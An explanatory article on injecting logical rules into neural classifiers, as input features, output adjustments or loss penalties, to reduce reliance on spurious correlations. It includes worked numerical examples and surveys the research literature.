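# Adding logical rules to neural classifiers to counter spurious correlations: input features, output adjustments and penalty terms

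## Spurious correlations, logical rules and the three places a rule can enter a classifier

A neural classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as an X-ray or a patient's record, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it by showing it labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can come to rely on any regularity in the examples, including a *spurious correlation*, which is a link between an input cue and the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. One proposed remedy is to supplement the examples with logical rules from people who know the domain. A rule can enter the classifier as an extra input feature, as an adjustment to its output, or as a penalty term in the quantity that training minimises.

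The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects real cases. Pneumonia classifiers relied on hospital identifiers, image classifiers on photographers' tags, and models of product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing on production speed instead of the forces that matter. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a signature, and attackers can also plant them. The survey's definition is broader than the one above because it includes any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task, even one that never fails. Rules are meant to fix the errors caused by irrelevant cues that do fail, since a cue that never fails doesn't reduce accuracy.

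Large models have this problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on questions about images built around 124 spurious patterns, and even the best models of that time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

### Why minimising average loss picks up spurious cues

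Training usually means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $N$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's output. The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. It is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.303 if it is 0.1. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation.

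The formula does not take into account what a prediction is based on. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, give the example of a classifier that recognises cows by detecting grassland. It scores well as long as most cows stand on grass but performs much worse on a cow at a beach. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explains that minimising average error leads to the use of every feature that is informative on average, whether or not its relation to the label will last. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits that had a fixed colour per digit in training and shuffled or inverted colours at test. A simple network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 23% on the test set.

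A network uses a spurious cue because the cue is informative, but that doesn't explain why it often uses the cue instead of a better signal that is also present. One reason is that the relevant features may be noisier than the spurious ones, which makes the spurious ones better predictors in the training data. Another is simplicity. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a fairly simple data model in which plain training of a two-layer network fails to learn the features that determine the label.

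LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the process from start to finish in another small network. Their inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they match, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the spurious cue, which agrees with the label on most examples. They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps, each using one batch of examples. The weight on the third entry grows exponentially fast at the start. By then the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so learning slows down and the real signal stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and to 0% on the others. This happens with roughly as much data as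 the network would need to learn the real signal if the cue were absent.

The proof covers only extreme correlations, where the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real signal, but without forgetting the cue. In their set-up, a perfect classifier that ignores the cue exists, but gradient descent does not find it. A noisy signal makes the problem worse, because even an ideal minimiser of the average loss then relies on the cue. The running example at the end of this section has a noisy signal.

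### Rules and truth degrees

A rule is a logical statement about the domain, usually of the form "if the antecedent holds, then the consequent holds". De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, use a hospital for illustration: if a surgical patient over 60 waits more than two hours for antibiotics, complications will follow. In logical notation,

$$\forall l\;\big(\mathrm{WaitTime}(l) > 2 \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Age}(l) > 60 \;\rightarrow\; P(l)\big)$$

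where $l$ is a patient's record so far and $P(l)$ is the statement, which the classifier has to judge, that this patient will have complications. The antecedent is everything to the left of the arrow and the consequent is $P(l)$. In classical logic the rule is false in exactly one case, namely when the antecedent is true and the consequent false.

Gradient descent requires a measure of whether a small change in the weights makes things slightly better or slightly worse, so a *truth degree*, a number from 0 to 1, replaces true and false. The truth degree of $P(l)$ is the classifier's probability of complications. "Not" turns a degree $u$ into $1-u$. A common choice for "and" is the product of the two degrees, and a common choice for "if $a$ then $b$" is $1 - a + ab$. If the antecedent holds ($a = 1$), the rule's truth degree equals the probability of complications, so raising that probability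 from 0.3 to 0.8 also raises the truth degree from 0.3 to 0.8. If the antecedent is false ($a = 0$), the rule has degree 1 whatever the network outputs.

"For all patients" needs one more step, from many truth degrees to a single one. De Santis and colleagues use

$$1 - \Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $u_i$ is the truth degree for patient $i$ and $p \geq 1$ sets the strictness. With four patients at 1, 1, 1 and 0, the result is 0.75 for $p=1$ and 0.5 for $p=2$, so a larger $p$ gives one bad violation more weight. None of these formulas is the only possible one. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey of the field, describe a whole family of such logics that differ in their choice of operators.

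### Four kinds of rule

The antibiotics rule assigns a label when the input meets a condition. Giunchiglia and colleagues call such rules input-output constraints. They think researchers studied these first because many classifiers were built by hand before machine learning spread, and rules of the form "if the input has these features, then this class" were plentiful. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) uses a more general version, in which a precondition on the input implies a postcondition on the output. Rules of this kind are the most obviously useful against a spurious correlation because they point to a signal that an expert expects to last, and the expert can write them without knowing what the spurious cue is.

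Other rules relate labels to one another, such as "every shark is a fish" and "no shark is a trout". These rules exclude certain combinations of outputs regardless of the input, so they limit the effect of a spurious cue only indirectly. A network that mistakes a trout for a shark because the water is dark still satisfies "every shark is a fish" as long as it also outputs "fish". Rules of this kind need at least two labels, so they don't apply to a classifier with a single yes-or-no label.

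Some rules do not mention the label. In the hospital example of De Santis and colleagues, where the label is complications, staff must review a patient's medical history before the physical examination, and elderly diabetic patients need special monitoring. Such rules can still affect the classifier, either because their truth values are useful inputs or because training on them changes internal representations that the main prediction also uses.

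The last kind of rule restricts the evidence that a classifier may use. Stammer and colleagues consider scenes that belong to a class if they contain a large cube and a large cylinder, in a training set where all the large cubes happen to be grey. Their rule is "never focus on the color to make your decision". Checking this rule requires an estimate of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction, as well as the input and output. They add a term to the loss that depends on this estimate. Unlike the other kinds, this kind of rule names the spurious cue, so someone must find the cue before writing the rule.

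A rule's source matters as much as its form. De Santis and colleagues take some rules from experts and extract others automatically, partly by searching statistically for correlations between data attributes and outcomes. If the data are misleading, this search can produce a rule that only restates a spurious correlation in logical notation.

### Three injection points

An *injection point* is the place where a rule enters the classifier. In the formulas below, $r(x)$ is a signal computed from the input using the rule. It is +1 when the rule indicates the positive label and −1 when it indicates the negative label.

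At the input, the signal becomes a *rule feature*, an extra number next to the ordinary inputs:

$$\text{output} = f_\theta\big(x,\, r(x)\big)$$

A rule feature is the truth value of a rule or of its antecedent. A chemist might add a feature that equals 1 if a molecule has three fused benzene rings and 0 otherwise, an example from *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021). Training then determines the feature's weight, which can be zero.

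At the output, an *output adjustment* changes the class scores so that they agree more with the rule. For two classes, let $z_\theta(x)$ be the network's score for the positive class on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities). The simplest adjustment is

$$z'(x) = z_\theta(x) + \beta\, r(x)$$

with a strength $\beta \geq 0$. Developers can apply it during training, at prediction time or both, and the choice turns out to matter a good deal. Stricter versions leave the network no way to break the rule. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) does this with an added layer that guarantees that the outputs satisfy a set of input-dependent if-then rules. Such layers are hard to build, because "either the antecedent is false or the consequent is true" splits the permitted outputs into separate regions, and gradient methods do not move easily between them.

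In the training loss, a *penalty term* grows as the outputs violate the rule:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, v\big(x_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The violation $v$ can be one minus the rule's truth degree, and the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$. After training, the rule is gone and only its effect on the classifier's weights remains, so, as Giunchiglia and colleagues note, methods that work through the loss cannot guarantee that the classifier will obey the rule. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) makes the same distinction between a "soft" rule in the loss and one that is part of the prediction mechanism.

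De Santis and colleagues divide the methods differently, into feature expansion, output refinement and parallel constraints. They also compared the three in an experiment on business process records. The first two categories match input features and output adjustments fairly well, but "parallel constraints" is much narrower than "penalty term" because it covers only rules that do not mention the label. All three of their methods also act through the training loss, because their classifier is a logic tensor network (LTN), a framework that trains a network to raise the combined truth degree of labelled examples and rules.

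Dash and colleagues divide methods by whether they change the input, the loss or the architecture, meaning the network's structure or parameters. An output adjustment made by an extra layer would count as a change of architecture. KBANN, a system from around 1990 that Giunchiglia and colleagues describe, would also count as one. It turned the facts in a set of rules into input neurons, the intermediate conclusions into hidden neurons and the final conclusions into output neurons. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) keeps the loss and the structure as categories and adds embedding, which converts knowledge into numerical arrays for training. Dash and colleagues say they use their division for ease of exposition and expect practitioners to combine the types.

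### A running example

In a simple example, a task has two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and two signals that take the same values. The rule signal $r$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training and use. The spurious cue $s$ agrees with the label 95% of the time in training and 50% of the time in use. The signals are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, an error in $r$ does not change the probability of an error in $s$.

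Under that independence the evidence from the two signals adds up on the log-odds scale, a fact for which *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives the general formula. (The formula also has a term for unequal label frequencies, which is zero here.) The best possible classifier on the training data is therefore

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid r,s)}{P(y=-1 \mid r,s)} = r\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.197\,r + 2.944\,s$$

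since $0.90/0.10 = 9$ and $0.95/0.05 = 19$. The weight on $s$ is the larger one, so whenever the two signals conflict the prediction follows $s$. In effect the classifier always predicts $s$, and $r$ only changes how confident it is.

| | Share of training examples | Share of examples in use | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ and $s$ both match the label | 85.5% | 45% | right |
| Only $s$ matches | 9.5% | 5% | right |
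| Only $r$ matches | 4.5% | 45% | wrong |
| Neither matches | 0.5% | 5% | wrong |

The rows with a correct prediction add up to 95% accuracy in training and 50% in use. A classifier that used $r$ alone would get 90% in both.

On the training data, the average loss is 0.325 for the best classifier that uses $r$ alone and 0.119 for the best one that uses both signals, so minimising the loss favours a classifier that uses the cue. In use, the classifier with both signals has an average loss of 0.790, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting a probability of 0.5, because it is often confident and wrong.

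Real networks behave like this on such data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* includes an experiment with a stable signal that is right 75% of the time and an unstable one. The unstable signal is right 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in the other and 10% at test. A three-layer network with plain training had 9.9% accuracy at test, while a method designed to find signals with a stable relation to the label had 74.9%.

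More data of the same kind would not help in the running example, because 2.197 and 2.944 are already the exact optimum for unlimited data. The two signals conflict in only 14% of training examples ($s$ is right in 9.5% and $r$ in 4.5%), and the predicted label depends on which signal the classifier follows only in these examples. A held-out test set from the same source has the same proportions, so a developer who compared the two classifiers on it would find the one that uses $r$ alone five percentage points less accurate and would probably discard it.

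## Rules as extra input features

Adding a rule as an input feature is the simplest way to give a classifier the rule, because neither the loss nor the training procedure has to change. The developer writes a small program that evaluates the rule, or only its antecedent, on an input. The program runs on every training example and appends the result to that example's inputs. It also has to run on every new input at prediction time, because the result is now one of the network's inputs.

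De Santis and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that diabetic patients over 60 need special monitoring:

$$\mathrm{Age}(l) > 60 \,\wedge\, \mathrm{HasCond}(l, \mathrm{Diabetes}) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{SpecMon}(l)$$

The feature is the truth value of the antecedent, which is 1 for diabetic patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else. If a record holds age and diabetes as two numbers, the record of a 72-year-old with diabetes changes from (72, 1) to (72, 1, 1), and that of a 45-year-old with diabetes changes from (45, 1) to (45, 1, 0). The truth value of the whole rule would be less useful, because it is also 1 for every patient outside this group. When the consequent is the label, as in the antibiotics rule, the developer can use only the antecedent, because the label is unknown at prediction time and a feature computed from it would leak the answer during training.

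A rule feature can also record by how much an input satisfies or violates a rule. Borghesi, Baldo and colleagues (2020), in *Injective Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks for Transprecision Computing*, predicted how far a program's result drifts when the program stores its variables with fewer bits. (The target is a number instead of a class, but the features work the same way.) If a program copies variable 4 into variable 1, extra bits in variable 4 are wasted, so a sensible configuration satisfies $x_4 \leq x_1$, where $x_i$ is the number of bits for variable $i$. Their feature is the difference $x_1 - x_4$, which is negative when the configuration breaks the rule. Their example program adds variables 2 and 3, holds the sum in variable 4 and copies it into variable 1, so it has three such rules. For the bit counts (27, 45, 35, 40) the features are $x_1 - x_4 = -13$, $x_4 - x_2 = -5$ and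 $x_4 - x_3 = 5$, which means two violations. (The paper's printed example has two of the signs the other way round. These values follow its formula.)

Software can also generate rule features. Dash and colleagues describe *propositionalisation*, in which a logic-based learning system turns background knowledge, such as the definitions of benzene rings and fused rings, into a long list of true-or-false features. These features cannot share variables, so if one records that a molecule contains a benzene ring and another that it contains a fused ring, the network cannot determine whether both refer to the same ring unless a third feature covers that combination. Someone therefore has to specify every useful combination in advance, and the list becomes so long that developers usually select features in a separate step before training.

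### Easier to learn, but no new information

A rule feature is a function of the input, so it cannot tell an ideal classifier anything new. If $r(x)$ is the feature, then

$$P(y \mid x, r(x)) = P(y \mid x)$$

because anyone who knows $x$ can work out $r(x)$. Information theory has a general version of this, the data processing inequality, which states that computing on data never increases its mutual information with another quantity (mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another). The only exception is a rule that reads a field the network does not receive, and in that case the gain comes from the new field.

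Real networks are not ideal classifiers, though. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as its plain text, yet predicting the label from the plain text is far easier. They define *usable information* relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[X](Y)\big]$$

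The first term is the lowest average loss that a model in the family can reach without seeing the input, and the second is the lowest it can reach with the input. Computation can increase the difference between them, which is the usable information. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's set-up, for example, the label depends on whether two entries differ. A linear classifier's lowest possible loss is 0.693, the same as guessing, with or without the two entries, so their usable information is zero. If the developer appends a feature that equals 1 when the entries differ, the loss can fall to zero and the usable information rises to 0.693, the maximum for two equally common labels.

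A more flexible network could compute such a pattern itself but may need many examples to learn it. The features of Borghesi and colleagues are a good test of this, because any neuron in the first layer can compute a difference such as $x_1 - x_4$ with two weights. Even so, with 5,000 training examples, adding the features cut the average error of four networks by 39.7%. Three of the four did better with the features and 1,000 examples than without them and 5,000. The widest network had an error of 0.048 with the features and 1,000 examples, compared with 0.057 without them and 5,000.

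Most of the average gain came from one of the six programs, which prices financial options and has 15 variables, more than any other. On that program the widest network's error fell from 0.184 to 0.035, and on the other five it hardly changed. The survey *Improving Deep Learning Models via Constraint-Based Domain Knowledge* (Borghesi, Baldo and Milano, 2020) recommends extra features when data are scarce, but in these tests the percentage reduction in error was smaller with 500 examples than with 5,000 for all four networks. The benefit seems to depend at least as much on how hard the pattern is to find as on the amount of data. None of these tests involved a spurious cue, since the training and test examples came from the same source.

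### Which predictive features networks prefer

When the data contain a spurious cue, making the rule's pattern easy to learn helps only if the network then relies on that pattern more than on the cue. Experiments on competing features show that ease of learning can strongly affect which feature a network relies on.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. In one of the paper's datasets, a single threshold on the first feature separates the classes, while on every other feature the classes alternate in five bands. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance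 to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones changed essentially nothing. The networks also relied exclusively on the simple feature in a noisier version of the dataset, where it was less predictive than the complex ones. A true-or-false rule feature needs only one threshold, so by this measure, adding it to the input turns a complex pattern into one of the simplest features available to the network.

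Neural networks do not always rely this heavily on the simplest feature. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that complex features can keep their predictive power when the simple ones are informative only for some subgroups.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's *predictivity*, meaning how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, meaning how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with two signals, one right 90% of the time and the other 85%, and made the second more available by multiplying it by a factor 64 times as large. Networks with a hidden layer of nonlinear units then relied too much on the worse signal, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were almost free of this bias. (The two properties are not fully separate in practice: *Shortcut Features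 as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises.)

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide two-layer network mathematically, with some approximations, and found that its output is more sensitive to the signal with the larger product $a_i \mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the signal's scale and $\mu_i$ measures how far apart the two classes lie on it. The developer chooses the scale of a rule feature, so entering it as ±10 instead of ±1, or appending several copies, should make it more available without making it more accurate.

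The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a candidate model $p$ on $N$ examples is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the model, which they estimate from how many examples it takes to learn, and $D(p)$ is its average loss per example. With little data the first term dominates and simple models win. With more data the second term takes over and the most predictive model wins, whether or not its features are reliable. They tested this on images of digits with a spurious colour and a small watermark that was predictive but required memorising many patterns. The training-set sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. In the watermark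 experiment, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then declined as the networks learned the watermarks.

### The running example with a rule feature

Suppose the network in the running example cannot compute the rule signal $r$ from the raw inputs, so it initially relies only on the spurious cue $s$. The developer then supplies $r$ exactly. Training moves the classifier to the optimum worked out earlier, with weights of 2.197 on $r$ and 2.944 on $s$. Because the weight on $s$ is larger, the classifier still follows $s$, and its accuracy in use stays at 50%.

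Suppose $s$ agreed with the label only 85% of the time in training, instead of 95%. Its weight would then be $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735$, which is less than the 2.197 for $r$. The prediction would therefore follow $r$, and accuracy in use would rise from 50% to 90%.

| Accuracy of $s$ in training | Inputs | Accuracy in use | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $s$ only | 50% | 1.524 |
| 95% | $s$ and $r$ | 50% | 0.790 |
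| 85% | $s$ only | 50% | 1.030 |
| 85% | $s$ and $r$ | 90% | 0.474 |

The feature lowers the loss in both cases because it makes the classifier less confident when $r$ and $s$ disagree. But the cue still raises the loss even where the rule outweighs it. A classifier that used $r$ alone would have a loss of 0.325 in use, compared with 0.474 here. When the signals conflict, the classifier gives $r$'s label a probability of only 61%, although in use that label is right 90% of the time.

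A rule feature helps against a spurious cue only if training already gives the rule more weight than the cue. If the two signals are independent given the label and there is enough data, the rule must be more accurate than the cue on the training set. Several weaker cues can also outweigh the rule together. Two independent cues that are each right 85% of the time in training have a combined weight of 3.469 when they agree, compared with 2.197 for the rule. If both cues are uninformative in use, they agree on half of the examples, and the classifier is right on 50% of those. On the other half, the cues cancel out and the classifier follows the rule, so overall accuracy is 70%.

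With limited data, the reward also depends on how hard each signal is to learn. The formula of Marty and colleagues gives a rough estimate, although it compares models that use one signal each, whereas real networks blend them. With $s$ at 85%, the average training loss is 0.423 for $s$ alone and 0.325 for $r$ alone. If $r$ is 100 units harder to learn from the raw inputs (an arbitrary figure), it becomes the better choice only above about $100/0.098 \approx 1{,}020$ examples. Supplying $r$ as a feature removes most of that extra difficulty, so $r$ becomes the better choice with far fewer examples. With $s$ at 95%, the loss for $s$ alone is 0.199, which is lower than for $r$, so more data only increases the cue's advantage. A rule feature can then be the better choice only if the cue is harder to learn, and only on small datasets, up to about 790 examples if the cue is 100 units harder.

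Rescaling the feature also has only a temporary effect. For example, if a linear classifier starts with zero weights, with $s$ at 95% and the rule feature entered as ±2, the first gradient step raises the rule's contribution to the score in proportion to $2^2 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ and the cue's in proportion to 0.9, where 0.8 and 0.9 are the average products of each signal with the label. Early in training, the classifier follows the rule and is 90% accurate in use. Further training brings the rule's contribution to 2.197 and the cue's to 2.944 regardless of the scale, and accuracy in use drops to 50%. Accuracy on held-out data from the training source rises from 90% to 95%, so a developer who monitors it has no reason to stop early.

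The network doesn't have to use a rule feature. Xu and colleagues include this freedom in their definition and call it *optional ignorance*. The network also doesn't have to follow the rule. A feature made from the antecedent doesn't contain the consequent, so the network has to learn from the labels what the antecedent implies. Suppose that in a hospital's old records, the only patients over 60 who waited more than two hours for antibiotics were the mildest cases, and most of them recovered well. A feature for "over 60 and waited more than two hours" would then get a weight that lowers the predicted risk of complications, which contradicts the rule.

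If the records contain no patients over 60 who waited too long, the feature is 0 in every training example. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the loss never changes this feature's weights, and they keep their random starting values unless some other term shrinks them. When such a patient first appears, the feature will then shift the network's output by an arbitrary amount.

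## Rules as adjustments to the classifier's output

An output adjustment changes the class scores after the network has computed them. The developer chooses the rule's weight, whereas training sets the weight of a rule feature. The developer can easily lose this control if the network trains with the adjustment in place, because the network can learn to offset it.

### A fixed bonus for the class a rule favours

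The adjustment $z'(x) = z_\theta(x) + \beta\, r(x)$ adds a bonus of $\beta$ to the log-odds of whichever class the rule indicates. Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, build the same kind of bonus into any neuron with a known meaning, such as a neuron that outputs a class probability:

$$y = g\big(Wx + \rho\, d(z)\big)$$

Here $Wx$ is the neuron's ordinary score, $g$ turns a score into a probability, $d(z)$ measures how true the rule's antecedent is, and $\rho \geq 0$ is the rule's strength. For an antecedent with two parts joined by "and", $d(z) = \max(0,\, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the parts' truth degrees. Truth degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 give $d(z) = 0.7$, and the bonus is zero if either part is false.

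A bonus changes uncertain predictions the most. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. An infinite $\rho$ makes the rule absolute, while with a small $\rho$ the network's output can override it.

### Projection and the teacher network

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, look for the predicted distribution that fits the rule better while staying close to the network's own. Let $p$ be the network's distribution over labels and $t(x,y)$ the truth degree of the rule if input $x$ has label $y$. The adjusted distribution $q$ minimises

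$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + C\lambda\big(1 - \mathbb{E}_q[t(x,y)]\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, $\lambda$ is the developer's confidence in the rule and $C$ is an overall strength. They adapted this from *posterior regularisation*, a method from 2010 that places constraints on a model's predicted distribution. The problem has an exact solution:

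$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, \exp\{-C\lambda\,(1 - t(x,y))\}$$

With two classes, this projection also adds a bonus to the log-odds. The bonus is $C\lambda\,[t(x,+1) - t(x,-1)]$, which follows from dividing the formula for one class by the formula for the other. For a rule that is fully true under one label and fully false under the other, $\beta = C\lambda$.

Under their main rule, a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. With their settings ($C = 6$, $\lambda = 1$) and their way of computing truth degrees, the projection adds $6\,(b - 0.5)$ to the log-odds of "positive", where $b$ is the network's own probability that clause B is positive. If the network's probability of "positive" is 0.30 for the whole sentence and 0.90 for clause B, the projection adds 2.4 to the log-odds, which raises the sentence's probability to 0.83.

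Hu and colleagues also use the projection to train the network. They call the network the *student* and its projected version the *teacher*. At every step they recompute the teacher from the current student and then update the student on a mixed loss:

$$(1-\pi)\,\ell\big(y,\, p\big) + \pi\,\ell\big(q,\, p\big)$$

The first part rewards correct labels, and the second rewards agreement with the teacher. In the sentiment task, $\pi$ starts near zero because an untrained student produces a poor teacher, and then it rises. After training, the developer can use the student alone or the student with one last projection.

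### Residual corrections with a learned strength

In both of these forms the developer chooses the strength. Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN), which Daniele and Serafini (2020), in *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge*, describe, learn it from the data. KENN treats "if $a$ then $b$" as the equivalent statement "not $a$, or $b$". The cheapest way to make an "or" statement truer is to raise its largest part, so an extra layer adds most of the correction there. For part $i$ of rule $c$, the correction to the score is

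$$\delta_i = w_c \cdot \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

where $v_i$ is the current score of that part (the score of "not $a$" is minus the score of $a$) and $w_c \geq 0$ is the rule's learned weight. Take the rule that every dog is an animal, with a score of 2 for "dog" (probability 0.88), a score of 0 for "animal" (0.50) and $w_c = 1$. The parts "not dog" and "animal" have scores of −2 and 0, so they receive 0.12 and 0.88 of the correction. The probability of "animal" rises to 0.71 and that of "dog" falls slightly, to 0.87.

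The layer adds up the corrections from all rules, and *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains* (2022) notes that rules that share labels may be only partly satisfied. *Knowledge Enhanced Graph Neural Networks for Graph Completion* (2023) places the same kind of layer on networks that classify graph nodes.

For a rule from an input fact $a$ to a label, Daniele and Serafini give known facts extreme scores (±500 in their experiments). If $a$ is true, "not $a$" scores −500 and KENN adds the whole correction $w_c$ to the label's score. If $a$ is false, KENN adds nothing to the label's score. In this case, KENN is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus of learned size when the rule applies, or a rule feature whose weight cannot be negative.

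Daniele and Serafini consider it a strength that training can reduce $w_c$ to zero when the data contradict a rule, which protects the classifier from wrong rules. The same mechanism can discard a correct rule when the data are misleading. KENN would learn a weight of zero for the antibiotics rule from the hospital records in which the over-60s who waited longest happened to be the mildest cases.

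### Conditioning on the permitted combinations

When a classifier outputs several labels, a rule can exclude some combinations of them. *Conditioning* sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$P(y \mid x, \kappa) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \models \kappa]}{P(\kappa \mid x)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the rule, $\mathbb{1}[y \models \kappa]$ is 1 if combination $y$ satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and $P(\kappa \mid x)$ is the total probability of the permitted combinations.

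Suppose a classifier that treats labels as independent gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "shark" and 0.3 for "fish", and the rule is that every shark is a fish.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shark and fish | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Shark, not fish | 0.42 | 0 |
| Fish, not shark | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The permitted combinations had a total probability of 0.58, so conditioning divides each one's probability by 0.58. The most probable combination changes from the impossible "shark, not fish" to "neither".

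Conditioning resolves a contradiction in favour of the label the network is more confident about, and that confidence can come from a spurious cue. If the image shows a seal and dark water has raised the probability of "shark" to 0.9, while that of "fish" is 0.4, the most probable permitted combination is "shark and fish", at 0.78. Conditioning has then increased the number of wrong labels from one to two.

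The calculation can also require a prohibitive amount of computation as the number of classes grows, depending on the form of the rules. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) points this out and notes that many papers test such methods only on problems too small to reveal it. The species dataset iNaturalist, by contrast, has 5,089 classes.

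### Adjusting after training or during it

*Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) distinguishes two uses of conditioning. *Semantic conditioning* applies it both in the training loss and at prediction time. *Semantic conditioning at inference* trains the network normally and conditions only its predictions, so developers can change the rules later without retraining.

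The two uses train the network differently. If the correct labels satisfy the rule, the loss under semantic conditioning is

$$-\ln P(y \mid x, \kappa) = -\ln P(y \mid x) + \ln P(\kappa \mid x)$$

The last term is negative whenever the network gives some probability to forbidden combinations. If "neither" is the correct answer in the table above, the ordinary loss is 1.273 and the conditioned loss is 0.728. Training therefore puts less pressure on the network to avoid forbidden combinations, since the conditioning step removes them anyway. (The semantic loss, a penalty term, has the opposite sign and adds to that pressure.)

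The running example shows how much the timing can matter. After ordinary training, the classifier's log-odds are $2.197\,r + 2.944\,s$, where $r$ is the rule signal and $s$ the spurious cue. A bonus of $\beta$ added after training gives

$$z' = (2.197 + \beta)\,r + 2.944\,s$$

When the signals conflict, the prediction follows $r$ once $\beta$ exceeds $2.944 - 2.197 = \ln(19/9) = 0.747$, and accuracy in use rises from 50% to 90%. The threshold increases with the cue's reliability in training, and would be $\ln(99/9) = 2.398$ for a cue that was right 99% of the time. If the network could not compute $r$ at all, it would put no weight on $r$, and $\beta$ would have to exceed the cue's weight of 2.944.

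Relying on the cue again helps on held-out data from the training source, so those data give the developer no reason to add a bonus. The developer has to choose $\beta$ based on how much they trust the rule.

If the same bonus is also present during training, the best total for the training data is still $2.197\,r + 2.944\,s$, so the network lowers its own weight on $r$ to $2.197 - \beta$. With a bonus of 2, its own weight is 0.197, the total is unchanged, and accuracy in use stays at 50%. KENN gives the same result, because the data determine only the sum of the rule's learned weight and the network's own weight on $r$.

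A network that cannot compute $r$ still compensates for the bonus $\beta$ by raising its weight on the cue $s$. In training, $s$ is right in 68% of the conflicts, so the optimal weight on $s$ always exceeds $\beta$. For $\beta = 4$, the optimal weight is about 4.59. Predictions therefore still follow the cue, with more confidence than before.

These results assume unlimited data. When examples are few, a bonus in training can help the network learn. Li and Srikumar gave a reading-comprehension model a rule to match related words in the question and the text. The rule raised the model's score from 57.5 to 61.5 with 10% of the training data, and from 75.7 to 77.4 with all of it. They say that for this rule their method is essentially the same as adding a fixed feature.

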